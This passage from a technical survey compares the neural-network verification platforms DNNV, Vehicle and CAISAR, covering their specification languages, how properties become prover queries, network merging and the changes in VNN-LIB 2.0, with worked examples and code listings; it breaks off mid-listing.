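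$$\gamma\,\frac{Wx + b - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta \;=\; \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}W\,x + \left(\frac{\gamma(b-\mu)}{\sigma} + \beta\right)$$

This is again a matrix multiplication and an addition, so one layer with different weights can replace both. Marabou and Neurify, which did not support batch normalisation, can then read the network. DNNV has six more such simplifications. They remove operators that do nothing, turn a matrix multiplication followed by an addition into one "Gemm", merge consecutive Gemms and some consecutive convolutions, fold padding into the next layer, and move activation functions ahead of reshaping steps.

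**Reducing the property.** Some provers accept only one type of property. MIPVerify, for instance, accepts only local robustness. DNNV gets round this by attaching a small extra network to the end of the original one. Shriver and colleagues use a classifier of clothing as their example: whenever it answers "coat", the score for "pullover" must not be lower than the score for "sneaker". With only these three classes and scores $c$, $p$ and $s$, an output violates the property if $p - c \leq 0$, $s - c \leq 0$ and $p - s < 0$. The extra network computes

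$$S = \max(0,\, p - c) + \max(0,\, s - c) + \max(0,\, p - s - b')$$

where $b'$ is the largest number below zero that the computer can represent. Each term is zero exactly when its condition holds, so $S = 0$ means a violation. With $c = 5$, $p = 1$ and $s = 3$, all three terms are zero. If $p$ and $s$ swap values, the last term is about 2 and the output is acceptable. The extended network has two outputs, $S$ and a constant 0, and the new property requires the first always to be larger. In other words, the extended network must always choose its first class, which is a question that MIPVerify can answer. If there are several ways to violate the original property, DNNV creates one such problem for each, much like the nine queries for the digit classifier.

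Shriver and colleagues prove that this reduction preserves the answer, assuming every number has a largest number below it. This holds for floating-point numbers but not for real numbers. A prover that works with real numbers could therefore miss a violation between $b'$ and zero, though this gap is too small to matter for most purposes.

When a prover returns a counterexample, DNNV runs the network on it to confirm that it violates the property, but DNNV does not check Valid verdicts this way.

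DNNV lets provers work with more benchmarks. Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks from the papers that had evaluated the 13 provers, and paired each benchmark with each prover to get 247 pairs. They excluded 24 pairs in which the prover could not handle the network's activation functions. Of the remaining 223, 68 (30%) worked without DNNV and 166 (74%) worked with it. The number of benchmarks that worked rose from 5 to 16 for the prover Planet and from 1 to 13 for nnenum.

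These figures show whether a prover can run on a benchmark, which is a much weaker result than reaching a verdict. A prover counted as unable to run a benchmark even if the only obstacle was the file format, so the figures do not separate the gains from simplification and reduction from those of plain conversion. Someone also has to put each benchmark into ONNX and DNNP first. This was impossible for one benchmark, a collision detector, because ONNX could not express its pooling layer.

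**Maintenance.** DNNV appears dormant. Its latest release, version 0.6.0, dates from 2 August 2022, according to Snyk's *dnnv*. As of late summer 2025, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source code, listed the last change as December 2024. According to *Deep Neural Network Verification*, DNNV's page in the Python package index, the platform needs Python 3.7, 3.8 or 3.9, the newest of which came out in 2020. The installable provers do not include α,β-CROWN or PyRAT.

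### Vehicle connects the network to the system around it

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke et al., 2022) introduces its platform with the example of a car on a straight road. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and a network steers it using the current and previous readings of an imprecise position sensor. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. A network prover cannot prove this alone, because the claim covers the car's movement over any number of steps.

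The team therefore split the problem. They wrote part of the proof in Agda, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks each step of a proof written by a person. That part shows that the car stays on the road if the network $f$ satisfies the following for every current reading $x$ and previous reading $y$:

$$|x| \leq 3.25 \;\wedge\; |y| \leq 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x, y) + 2x - y| < 1.25$$

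The prover then only has to establish this property of the network.

**Converting units.** In the version of the example that Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, use, the readings are in metres but the network expects values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The specification contains the conversion as a function that adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8. The engineer states the safety condition in metres and applies the network to the converted readings. Vehicle then works out what the condition means for the network's own inputs, $n_0$ and $n_1$. Since $x = 8n_0 - 4$ and $y = 8n_1 - 4$, the limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. The requirement that $f + 2x - y$ stay below 1.25 produces a query that looks for an input with

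$$f + 16n_0 - 8n_1 \geq 5.25$$

A second query covers the lower limit. The user never needs to see either query. CAISAR solves the same problem by building the conversion into the network's graph, whereas Vehicle changes only the constraints.

Vehicle has its own functional language with dependent types, which can contain values. `Tensor Real [28, 28]` is the type of a 28-by-28 grid of numbers, and a 32-by-32 grid has a different type. The compiler can therefore reject a mismatch in size, or an index beyond the end of a list, before any prover starts. The compiler also uses the type checker to explain why it cannot translate a specification, for example by tracing where two variables were multiplied together. This is useful because some of the Vehicle team's specifications are more than 300 lines long.

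A network trained only on examples often fails the property that its designers want to prove. Vehicle can turn the property into a loss function, whose value training is meant to reduce. In DL2, one of the five schemes Vehicle offers for this, the condition $a \leq b$ becomes $\max(0, a - b)$, which is zero when the condition holds and grows as the violation gets worse. Training with such a function makes the property more likely to hold but does not guarantee it, so the prover still has to check the finished network.

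Vehicle can also export the property to Agda, a proof assistant. The exported file declares the network as a function without giving its contents, and replaces the proof with a call to Vehicle, which looks up the stored verdict. This keeps the network's weights out of Agda, which could not easily hold them. The network in the 2022 example had over 20,000 nodes, which Daggitt and colleagues admit was "complete overkill" for the task. Marabou settled both queries in about 20 seconds on a laptop. Recent work in Coq, another proof assistant, had dealt with networks of 10 or 20 nodes.

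Agda relies on Vehicle, which relies on Marabou, and Agda does not check Marabou's reasoning. The Vehicle team has proved in Agda that the translations into queries and loss functions are sound, but has not proved this for the translation into Agda. Daggitt and colleagues want provers to supply certificates that the proof assistant can check efficiently.

### How Vehicle links queries to the property

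One property can turn into many queries, so Vehicle needs a record of how their results fit together. It keeps this record in a folder called the verification cache. For a property named `safe`, the manual for Vehicle lists these files:

- `safe-query1.txt`, `safe-query2.txt` and so on contain the queries for the prover.
- `safe.vcl-plan` contains the information needed to work out the status of `safe` from the results of the queries.
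- `safe.vcl-result` records whether the property was true or false.
- `safe-assignments` is a folder of any counterexamples, converted back into the variables of the specification.
- `.vcl-cache-index` lists the properties, with the location and hash of the specification, the networks and the datasets.

The plan is a tree whose branches stand for "and" or "or" and whose leaves are queries. For the car, the property holds if neither query has a solution.

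A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. The command `vehicle validate` recalculates the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. If someone has retrained the network since the proof, the hashes differ and the check fails. The command does not rerun Marabou, because a proof can take hours or days and Agda users may recheck their work several times a minute.

The check also fails if someone moves or renames a file, and Vehicle does not detect changes made to a network while verification is running. Matching hashes show only that the files are unchanged, not that Marabou's verdict was correct.

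Vehicle's `verify` command can run only one prover, Marabou. Vehicle can also write its queries in VNN-LIB, so an engineer could pass them to another prover by hand, but would then have to combine the results. Vehicle's developer page, *Verifier Backends*, lists other provers only as "under consideration". Unlike DNNV, Vehicle is active, and Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to it on 29 March 2026.

### Local robustness in DNNP and Vehicle

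Here is local robustness for one picture in DNNP, based on the example by Shriver and colleagues, with some names changed:

```
1   from dnnv.properties import *
2   from torchvision.datasets import FashionMNIST
3   from torchvision.transforms import ToTensor
4   N = Network("N")
5   data = FashionMNIST("/tmp", download=True, transform=ToTensor())
6   mean = 0.2860
7   std = 0.3530
8   k = Parameter("data_idx", type=int, default=1)
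9   x = (data[k][0][None, :].numpy() - mean) / std
10  eps = Parameter("epsilon", type=float) / std
11  Forall(p, Implies(
12    And((-mean / std) <= p <= ((1 - mean) / std),
13        (x - eps) < p < (x + eps)),
14    argmax(N(p)) == argmax(N(x))))
```

Line 5 downloads Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Lines 8 and 9 select one picture, `x`, and rescale it for the network, and line 10 rescales the largest allowed change. The formula requires the network to put every picture `p` in the same class as `x` if `p` has valid pixel values (line 12) and is close enough to `x` (line 13).

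The Vehicle version below follows a listing in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, with shorter names. Lines 13 and 14 add the rescaling from the DNNP example.

```
1   type Image = Tensor Real [28, 28]
2   type Label = Index 10
3   @network
4   classify : Image -> Tensor Real [10]
5   @parameter
6   epsilon : Real
7   @parameter(infer=True)
8   n : Nat
9   @dataset
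10  images : Tensor Image [n]
11  @dataset
12  labels : Tensor Label [n]
13  normalise : Image -> Image
14  normalise x = foreach i . foreach j . (x ! i ! j - 0.2860) / 0.3530
15  valid : Image -> Bool
16  valid x = forall i j . 0 <= x ! i ! j <= 1
17  small : Image -> Bool
18  small d = forall i j . -epsilon <= d ! i ! j <= epsilon
19  picks : Image -> Label -> Bool
20  picks x k = forall j . j != k =>
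21    classify (normalise x) ! k > classify (normalise x) ! j
22  robust : Label -> Image -> Bool
23  robust k x = forall d . small d and valid (x + d) => picks (x + d) k
24  @property
25  robustness : Tensor Bool [n]
26  robustness = foreach i . robust (labels ! i) (images ! i)
```

Lines 3 to 12 declare what the user must supply: a network, the largest allowed change, and the pictures with their labels. Vehicle infers `n`, the number of pictures. The `!` operator selects an element. Line 23 requires the network to still choose the label `k` if a change `d` is small and leaves a valid picture. Line 26 applies this requirement to every picture in the dataset. CAISAR's version resembles the earlier goal `sequencing`, but with one network instead of two.

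The published listing happens to show why types are useful. Its last line calls a function the listing never defines, apparently meaning `robust`, and passes the picture before the label, although `robust` takes the label first. Vehicle's type checker would reject both mistakes. DNNP has no type checker. CAISAR's type checker would catch the swapped arguments, but CAISAR treats a vector's length as a condition in the specification rather than part of its type.

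DNNP offers the most flexibility of the three in loading data, because the user can load data with the same Python code that prepared it for training. But the DNNP file in the example does not contain or fingerprint its data, so another user has to trust that the data they download is the same. Vehicle reads data from files and stores their hashes in the cache. CAISAR reads CSV files.

The handling of normalisation matters most for avoiding mistakes. In the DNNP example, `p` is already in the network's scale, so the user must rescale the picture, the valid range and the allowed change separately. If the user sets the limit to 0.01 but forgets to divide by `std` on line 10, the limit becomes about 0.0035 in the original brightness units. DNNV could then return Valid for a neighbourhood about a third as wide as the user intended. In Vehicle, `x` and `epsilon` stay in the original units, and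 the conversion appears only once. CAISAR's language allows the same style, as the specification of $\phi_1$ in physical units showed.

### The three platforms compared

| | DNNV | Vehicle | CAISAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | DNNP, embedded in Python | its own functional language | WhyML with additions for models and data |
| Type checking | none | yes, including the sizes of tensors | yes, but lengths are separate conditions |
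| Models | neural networks | neural networks | neural networks, support vector machines, gradient-boosted trees |
| Provers | 13, mostly from 2017 to 2020 | Marabou | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum and SAVer, plus general logic solvers |
| Output for proof assistants | none | Agda, with Rocq (the new name for Coq) in preparation | none documented for neural networks |
| Several verdicts | one prover per run, so the user compares them | combines the results of one property's queries | can run several provers and list which succeeded |

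Two other platforms, ProDeep and Socrates, are narrower. ProDeep puts several provers behind one interface with visualisation tools, but Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that it offers only a fixed set of datasets and the properties those provers already support. Socrates stores the network and the property in one structured text file and, according to Daggitt and colleagues, can check probabilistic properties, such as whether at most 10% of inputs violate a given property.

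### What the teams criticise in each other's work

In 2022, CAISAR's developers called DNNV the platform most similar to their own. They said the main difference was that DNNV does not combine the answers of several provers, which is accurate, since each DNNV command names one prover. They also argued that WhyML gives stronger theoretical guarantees than a language built on Python. DNNV's developers wanted to make provers easier to compare and benchmarks easier to reuse, and had never aimed to combine answers.

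Vehicle's developers objected in 2022 that DNNP is untyped and takes its meaning from Python, which makes it hard to connect to a proof assistant or to use from languages such as C++. The earlier DNNV paper argues for Python because users can reuse the code that prepared their training data. Both points are fair, and the choice depends on whether the specification has to support a larger proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, by a group that includes members of the Vehicle and CAISAR teams, later described DNNP as lacking quantifiers and strong typing. DNNP does lack strong typing, but its `Forall` is a quantifier, although the published part of its grammar has no "there exists".

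CAISAR's ACAS Xu specification is written in physical units, so Daggitt and colleagues went too far in 2025 when they wrote that neither DNNV nor CAISAR solves the embedding gap between physical quantities and query variables. Alberti and colleagues ran such specifications with several provers, although the added conversion made PyRAT time out on properties it could otherwise prove. Vehicle still goes further in that it can pass the result on to a proof about the whole system. Daggitt and colleagues are right that neither DNNV nor CAISAR supports training.

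Alberti and colleagues, in turn, criticize Vehicle's reliance on Marabou. They call Vehicle's language promising, but say that such languages also need to reach a wide range of provers. The joint paper likewise says that Vehicle connects to far fewer tools than CAISAR and cannot make several provers work together. In 2022, Vehicle's developers said they chose Marabou because it could handle the car's property and provers based on abstract interpretation could not. That property compares the network's output with its inputs in a single inequality. The developers also expected that adding other provers would be fairly easy, because only the last step of the translation was specific to Marabou. So far they have added the VNN-LIB output but no second prover.

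## How a specification becomes a query that a prover accepts

A WhyML goal can mention datasets, named functions and several networks, but most provers accept only one network and a list of conditions on numbered variables. To convert the goal, CAISAR's interpreter first evaluates everything that does not depend on an unknown input. Why3's general transformations then simplify the remaining formula, and further transformations adapt it to the chosen prover. CAISAR writes the result in the prover's format, and Why3 runs the prover and collects the answer.

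For a function with a contract, such as `run_phi1`, a component called the verification condition generator first turns the contract into a single formula to prove.

### From two rows of data to eight queries

One test in the CAISAR source code is small enough to follow from start to finish. It uses a network with five inputs and five outputs, and a CSV file with two rows. Each row holds a correct label and five numbers between 0 and 1. The first row has label 1 and the values 0, 1, 0.784, 0.020 and 0.776, rounded to three decimals. The goal is robustness around both rows, which means that the correct label must still score at least as high as every other label if each value changes by at most 0.01.

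CAISAR starts with the built-in functions. According to its manual, the interpreter replaces some with other symbols and computes the rest directly. Here it loads the network and the CSV file, which fixes the length of every vector at 5. The phrase "for every row" then becomes two statements.

Next, CAISAR splits the vectors into their elements. The unknown input $p$ becomes five variables, $p_0$ to $p_4$. The condition that every element lies between 0 and 1 becomes ten inequalities, and the limit of 0.01 on each change becomes ten more. CAISAR also moves the constants to one side, so $p_1 - 1 \leq 0.01$ becomes $p_1 \leq 1.01$. The requirement on the scores becomes four comparisons, one for each wrong label.

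One quantifier is left. If $P$ stands for the twenty bounds and $y_0$ to $y_4$ for the network's scores, the statement for the first row is now

$$\forall p,\quad P(p) \Rightarrow (y_1 \geq y_0 \,\wedge\, y_1 \geq y_2 \,\wedge\, y_1 \geq y_3 \,\wedge\, y_1 \geq y_4)$$

VNN-LIB has no "for all", so CAISAR negates the statement and asks whether some $p$ satisfies $P$ and breaks at least one of the four comparisons. It splits this into four queries, one for each comparison.

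The second row produces four more queries, which makes eight in total. The first one, with rounded numbers and added comments, looks like this:

```
; row 1, wrong label 0
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))     ; permitted range
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_0 -0.01))   ; within 0.01 of the row's value, 0
(assert (<= X_0 0.01))
; ... four bounds each for X_1 to X_4
(assert (>= Y_0 Y_1))     ; label 0 scores at least as high as label 1
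```

The other three queries for this row differ only in the last line. Each of the eight queries contains twenty input bounds. If CAISAR treated 100 MNIST pictures the same way, it would write 900 queries with 3,136 input bounds each, or more than 2.8 million bounds in total. Nobody could review such files by hand, so a reviewer has to read the specification and trust the program that expands it.

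An older version of the same test expected a single VNN-LIB query per row, with the four comparisons joined by "or". CAISAR has therefore written VNN-LIB 1.0 with an "or" in it, which supports the view that the format allows "or" and only some provers don't. Splitting the query into four lets more provers accept it, but each prover then has to analyse the same input region four times.

### Negation and strict inequalities

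Not every prover wants the negated form. Bobot (2024), a CAISAR developer, updated a set of tests in *Can convert to ONNX output terms*, a change to the platform's code. These tests list what two provers receive for the same goals:

| Goal | PyRAT's own format | Marabou's format |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi_1$: the COC score is at most 1500 | `y0 <= 3.9911` | `y0 >= 3.9911` |
| $y_0 \leq y_1$ and $y_2 \leq y_3$ | `y0 <= y1 and y2 <= y3` | two queries: `+y0 -y1 >= 0` and `+y2 -y3 >= 0` |

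PyRAT checks its enclosure of the outputs against the requirement, so its own format contains the requirement itself. Marabou searches for a violation, so CAISAR reverses each inequality and splits the "and" into two queries. PyRAT can also read VNN-LIB, and CAISAR then sends it the negated requirement, as in the test with two rows. The direction of an inequality therefore depends on the file format as well as the prover.

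The line for $\phi_1$ also shows how CAISAR handles units. CAISAR moved the rescaling of the inputs into the network, so the input bounds in these tests are still physical quantities, such as a distance of at least 55947.691. It rescaled the output bound to 3.9911 by rearranging the inequality.

According to the CAISAR manual, Marabou, nnenum and α,β-CROWN do not accept strict inequalities, so the platform replaces "less than" with "less than or equal to", which is "not correct in general" but is common practice. In the test with two rows, the exact negation of $y_1 \geq y_0$ is $y_0 > y_1$, but the query contains `(>= Y_0 Y_1)`, which also accepts a tie.

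Replacing a strict inequality with a non-strict one in a negated query can only add solutions, so if the prover finds none, the original property holds. The prover may, however, raise a false alarm by returning a tie that the property allows. The two published forms of $\phi_1$, one with "below 1500" and the other with "at most 1500", lead to the same query after this replacement. In a format that contains the requirement itself, relaxing a strict inequality would be unsafe, because the prover could return Valid for a network whose output reaches a limit it was supposed to stay below.

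### The graph behind the formats

CAISAR also has to translate the network. It converts every neural network and support vector machine into its Neural Intermediate Representation (NIR), a graph without loops that resembles ONNX. Each node records an operation, the shapes of its input and output arrays, and the type of number it uses. Because all these models share one form, CAISAR needs only one reader for each model format and one writer for each output format, instead of a separate converter for every pair. It handles gradient-boosted trees separately.

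The ONNX project revises its operators in numbered sets, and Alberti and colleagues built the NIR on a subset of set 13. CAISAR cannot represent a network that uses an operator outside this subset, even if the prover supports that operator. The developers have extended the subset over time. Version 2.0, for example, added `Gather`, which selects elements from an array and is essential for merging networks.

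From the NIR, CAISAR can write the model in two ways. Provers built for neural networks get an ONNX file together with the conditions in VNN-LIB or their own format. General-purpose solvers such as CVC5 and Z3 cannot read a network file, so CAISAR writes the network itself as formulas in SMT-LIB. For a network that computes $\max(0, 2x - 1)$, the formulas look roughly like this:

```
(assert (= z (- (* 2 x) 1)))
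(assert (= y (ite (>= z 0) z 0)))   ; ite means "if, then, else"
```

Every unit of the network adds lines like these, so the formula grows with the network. This route also developed more slowly: CAISAR's release history lists support for "Gemm", the basic layer of a plain feed-forward network, only from version 3.0 in January 2025. VNN-LIB makes it easier to add provers. When CAISAR gained support for the format, its developers said that connecting another prover that reads it would require editing only two small files.

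### Merging two networks into one

A formula with several networks still does not fit VNN-LIB 1.0 after all these steps. CAISAR solves this by graph editing, which moves the parts that the format cannot express into a new network. Alberti and colleagues illustrate it with the formula

$$\forall x_0, x_1, \varepsilon.\quad H(x_0, x_1, \varepsilon) \Rightarrow nn_2\big(nn_1(x_1),\; x_1 + \varepsilon\big) + nn_1(x_0) > 0$$

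Here $H$ sets bounds on the three unknowns. The formula uses $nn_1$ twice, passes one of its results to $nn_2$, adds $\varepsilon$ to an input and adds two outputs together. CAISAR looks through the formula for such expressions and converts them into NIR nodes. It turns each unknown into a `Gather` node that selects one element of the new network's input. The arithmetic operations `+`, `-`, `*` and `/` become `Add`, `Sub`, `Mul` and `Div` nodes. For each application of a network, CAISAR inserts a copy of that network's graph and connects its input to whatever the formula passes in. The result is a single network, $nn_3$, and a formula that VNN-LIB can express:

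$$\forall x_0, x_1, \varepsilon.\quad H(x_0, x_1, \varepsilon) \Rightarrow nn_3(x_0, x_1, \varepsilon) > 0$$

Two tiny networks make it possible to check this by hand. Let $nn_1(x) = \max(0, 2x - 1)$ and $nn_2(a, b) = a + b$, and take $x_0 = 1$, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In the original formula, $nn_1(x_1) = 0$ and $x_1 + \varepsilon = 0.6$, so $nn_2$ returns 0.6. Since $nn_1(x_0) = 1$, the total is 1.6. The merged network reaches the same number node by node:

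| Part of $nn_3$ | What it computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the array $(x_0, x_1, \varepsilon)$ | (1, 0.5, 0.1) |
| three `Gather` nodes | $x_0$, $x_1$ and $\varepsilon$ separately | 1, 0.5 and 0.1 |
| one copy of $nn_1$ | $\max(0,\, 2 \times 0.5 - 1)$ | 0 |
| `Add` | $0.5 + 0.1$ | 0.6 |
| `Concat` | joins the last two results into an array | (0, 0.6) |
| $nn_2$ | $0 + 0.6$ | 0.6 |
| another copy of $nn_1$ | $\max(0,\, 2 \times 1 - 1)$ | 1 |
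| `Add` | $0.6 + 1$ | 1.6 |

Suppose that $H$ allows $x_0$ from 0 to 1, $x_1$ from 0.2 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ from −0.1 to 0.1. The VNN-LIB query then needs six input bounds and one condition on the output, the negation of "greater than 0":

```
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
```

The smallest possible output is 0.1, at $x_0 = 0$, $x_1 = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = -0.1$, so the query has no solution and the property is valid. If $x_1$ can be as low as 0, the prover can find the counterexample $x_0 = 0$, $x_1 = 0$, $\varepsilon = -0.1$, for which $nn_3$ returns −0.1. These values are also inputs to the original formula, so an engineer can substitute them into it to check the violation.

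The goal `equality_up_to_delta` can be handled the same way. A merged network can subtract one network's output from the other's, and the difference must then lie between −0.125 and 0.125. A prover that doesn't support disjunction would need two queries, one for each limit.

### Where the translation can break

The prover must support every operator in the merged network, including some that the original networks may not need. CAISAR uses `Concat` to assemble a network's input from separate numbers. Plain Marabou doesn't support that operator, so it fails on merged networks even if it can read all the original files. Maraboupy, another version of the same prover, supports more operators and can accept queries that plain Marabou rejects.

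Number formats are a less visible problem. CAISAR writes its specifications in double precision, which uses 64 bits per number, but networks such as those of ACAS Xu calculate in single precision, which uses 32. The same decimal can therefore have a different value in each format. For example, 0.01 becomes about 0.0100000000000000002 in double precision and about 0.0099999998 in single precision. This tiny difference can change the result of a close comparison, and rounding errors can grow as they pass through the network's layers. Alberti and colleagues suspect that this mismatch may have caused a wrong answer from maraboupy in their ACAS Xu experiment.

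Even rearranging an inequality is exact only for real numbers. Mathematically, $373.94992\,y + 7.51888 \leq 1500$ is equivalent to an upper bound of about 3.9911 on $y$. But a computer rounds after each operation, so when $y$ is right at the bound, one form may hold and the other fail.

Graph editing can also make a network awkward for provers to process. Provers work best with large arrays, because they can handle a whole layer in a few matrix operations, but CAISAR's editing produces many small nodes that each hold one number. Rescaling the five inputs of ACAS Xu this way takes five `Gather`, five `Sub` and five `Div` nodes and a `Concat`, whereas two operations on the whole array would suffice. For an MNIST image, the merged graph would need 784 `Gather` nodes before the first layer of the original network. Alberti and colleagues acknowledge this overhead and leave open how much of a specification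 belongs in the network. Moving more of it into the graph lets users write more natural specifications, but the result may be too hard for provers to handle.

### Two measurements of the cost

Support vector machines give the clearest figures, because a specialised prover, SAVer, exists for comparison. To decide between two classes, an SVM calculates

$$d(x) = b + \sum_{k} c_k\, f(x \otimes S_k) - \sum_{l} c'_l\, f(x \otimes S'_l)$$

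The $S_k$ are support vectors (selected training examples) from one class, and the $S'_l$ are support vectors from the other. The operation $\otimes$ compares the input with a support vector, $f$ is an optional non-linear function, and $b$, $c_k$ and $c'_l$ are numbers learned in training. If $d(x)$ is positive, the model predicts the first class.

The NIR represents all of this as a graph. One group of nodes compares the input with the support vectors, and another computes the weighted sums for every pair of classes. A `Sign` node then determines the winner of each pair, and a last layer counts each class's wins. PyRAT can analyse this graph as if it were a neural network.

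The detailed times for the ten MNIST problems, on which the two provers agreed, are as follows:

| | SAVer | PyRAT through CAISAR |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest problem | 35 ms | 18,552 ms |
| Slowest problem | 53 ms | 22,001 ms |
| Mean of ten | 44.6 ms | 20,157 ms |

On average, PyRAT took about 452 times as long, and the ratio for individual problems ranged from 350 to 546. Alberti and colleagues call this roughly two orders of magnitude, though 452 is closer to three. PyRAT's times hardly varied, and the two problems with counterexamples took about as long as the eight without. This suggests that much of the time may go into fixed work, such as starting the prover and loading the graph. If so, the ratio would be smaller on harder problems, but this can't be confirmed here because all ten problems were easy.

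As long as SAVer still works, a user who only needs the robustness of an SVM has little reason to wait 20 seconds per input. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), the package of code and data behind the experiments, contains 100 inputs and a script that counts disagreements between the two provers. The script runs ten of the inputs by default, but anyone can extend the comparison to test the translation more thoroughly.

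The result for the goal `sequencing` is harder to interpret, because two provers timed out and the only answer was Invalid, from maraboupy. Alberti and colleagues write only that maraboupy could not prove the property, "most likely by finding a counterexample". They do not report running that counterexample through the two original networks, which would take seconds and settle whether the property fails. DNNV does this check automatically. Marabou and nnenum also needed small patches to accept merged networks.

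The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of merging from the difficulty of the problem. A perturbed input that passes through two networks is hard to analyse in any format, and nobody ran the same problem on a prover that accepts two networks directly. These provers could not finish the merged problem in an hour, but that isn't evidence that a different encoding would have been faster.

### The objection to merged networks

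Roy and colleagues, who designed VNN-LIB 2.0, regard merging two networks into one file as an unsatisfactory workaround for two reasons. One is that the prover analyses a file that nobody deploys. A real product runs the networks as two ONNX files, with other software passing data between them. If the merged file differs from the product in its wiring, rounding or a conversion step, a correct proof about the merged file may not apply to the product.

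Their other reason is efficiency. The network $nn_3$ contains two copies of $nn_1$, but nothing in the file marks them as copies. Suppose an engineer wants to show that $nn_1$ changes by at most 0.05 when its input changes by at most 0.01. A prover that uses plain intervals and treats the copies as unrelated finds that each output lies between 0 and 1, so it can only conclude that the difference lies between −1 and 1. A prover that can use the copies' identical weights can find a much tighter bound. The slope of $nn_1$ is never more than 2, so the outputs differ by at most 0.02 and the property holds.

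VNN-LIB 2.0 avoids both problems by letting a query declare several networks and mark them as equal. Roy and colleagues expect provers to become drastically more efficient if they can share bounds between copies, but their paper contains no measurements. Marking networks as equal also saves no time until a prover's developers rewrite it to use this information.

The main argument for merging is that graph editing lets engineers use provers that accept only one network and don't support the new format. Provers also tend to support ONNX operators better than unusual query conditions, so moving arithmetic into the network lets them check more properties. Maraboupy's answer on `sequencing` may be unreliable, but without merging, an engineer could not have expressed the query in VNN-LIB 1.0.

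Since version 2.0, users have also been able to inspect the merged network by saving it as an ordinary ONNX file with the option `--onnx-out-dir`. The artifact includes Netron, a program that displays ONNX graphs, and a script that generates an edited network, so that readers can compare it with the original. Comparing them visually works well for a graph as small as $nn_3$, but is much less useful for one with hundreds of `Gather` nodes, where a single wrong connection would be hard to see.

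Inspecting the generated file partly answers the objection about deployment, because an engineer can find out what the prover analysed. It must still be shown that the file and the deployed software compute the same thing. Information shared between copies is also still lost, unless a prover detects the copies on its own.

### Who checks the translation

Nobody has published a proof that CAISAR's translation preserves the meaning of a specification. In OCaml's release history, the developers state only that, for supported patterns, the generated ONNX file preserves the semantics of the original networks. The DNNV and Vehicle teams have such proofs for parts of their translations.

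Such a proof would be difficult for CAISAR at present. Roy and colleagues point out that one cannot formally prove that a tool generates correct VNN-LIB 1.0, because the format has no mathematical definition of what a query means. ONNX also lacks a mathematical definition, and graph editing depends on the exact meaning of operators such as `Gather` and `Concat`. A working group has been developing definitions for part of ONNX since 2024, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

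Without a proof that the translation is correct, most of the public evidence for it comes from tests. The CAISAR manual calls the tests in the source code non-regression tests. They compare the platform's output with a stored text, and a developer who changes the translation on purpose also updates that text. Bobot, for instance, renumbered the input variables and adjusted the expected queries in the same change. These tests catch accidental changes, but a mistake already in the stored text goes undetected unless somebody notices it while reading.

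The release history records that version 5.0 fixed a bug in the conversion from the NNet format to ONNX, but not whether the bug could have changed a verdict. Conversion errors are dangerous because every prover that receives the converted file analyses the same wrong network, so running more provers would not expose them.

An engineer can reduce this risk by exporting the merged network and comparing its outputs with those of the original networks on many inputs. Some inputs and networks would hide a wiring error. Suppose CAISAR had swapped $x_0$ and $x_1$ between the two copies of $nn_1$ in the $nn_3$ example. The result would still be 1.6, because $nn_2$ only adds its inputs. If $nn_2$ computed $2a + b$ instead, the correct network would still return 1.6 but the miswired one would return 2.6. One matching value is therefore weak evidence, but thousands of matches on realistic networks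 would make a wiring error unlikely.

Such a comparison is most valuable for Valid verdicts. An engineer can test an Invalid verdict by running the counterexample through the deployed networks, and can discard the verdict if the violation does not occur there. A Valid verdict comes with no input to test, so if the translation dropped an output or tightened a bound by mistake, the prover's answer would look the same as a correct proof.

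## What VNN-LIB 2.0 moves into the common format

CAISAR merges networks because a VNN-LIB 1.0 query can refer to only one. Version 2.0 removes that limit. It also has an exact mathematical definition, so a platform's developers can know what their translation has to produce.

### Four faults in version 1.0

Roy and colleagues set out to correct four faults in version 1.0: it has no grammar, limited expressive power, no types and no defined meaning. Without a grammar, published examples use different names for the same input, and no rule determines which is correct. ACAS Xu queries call the first input `X_0`, whereas a sample version 1.0 query in Roy and colleagues' paper calls it `X0`.

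Because VNN-LIB's expressive power was limited, some benchmark designers built parts of their properties into the networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes two such benchmarks. LinearizeNN requires the output of an aircraft-taxiing network to stay close to a linear function of its inputs. Its designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, because they could not compare the two in VNN-LIB. ml4acopf checks predictions for a power grid against physical constraints that involve sines and cosines, so its designers built that calculation into the network. Version 2.0 can express the LinearizeNN comparison directly, but the power-grid calculation must stay in the network because the new grammar has only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

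The lack of a defined meaning may be the most serious fault for safety work. Without one, nobody can prove that a platform generates the right queries, that a prover treats them correctly, or that a simplification preserves their meaning.

SMT-LIB solved similar problems for general logic solvers, but an SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, whereas a VNN-LIB query refers to a network in a separate ONNX file. Roy and colleagues kept this separation because it lets provers analyse the file that engineers deploy. The meaning of a query therefore depends on ONNX, whose semantics have no mathematical definition.

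### Declaring a network

A version 2.0 query gives the version of the format (left out of the examples below), declares one or more networks and ends with assertions. The query for $\phi_1$ could look like this:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X float32 [5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [5]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.6))
; ... the other input bounds
(assert (>= Y[0] 3.9911256459))
```

Here `float32` is a number type (single-precision floating point), and `[5]` means a list of five numbers. A type checker can reject `X[5]`, because the last element is `X[4]`. It also rejects any comparison or sum that mixes number types.

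The engineer links the name `acas` to an ONNX file when starting the prover, not in the declaration. The prover then matches inputs and outputs by their order, so the query still works if a new export of the network changes the names inside the file. But if a new export swaps two outputs of the same type and shape, the type checker cannot detect the swap.

A network can have several inputs and outputs. This one, adapted from an example by Roy and colleagues, takes a photograph and ten facts about it, and returns the position of an object and a score for each of 1,000 classes:

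```
(declare-network detector
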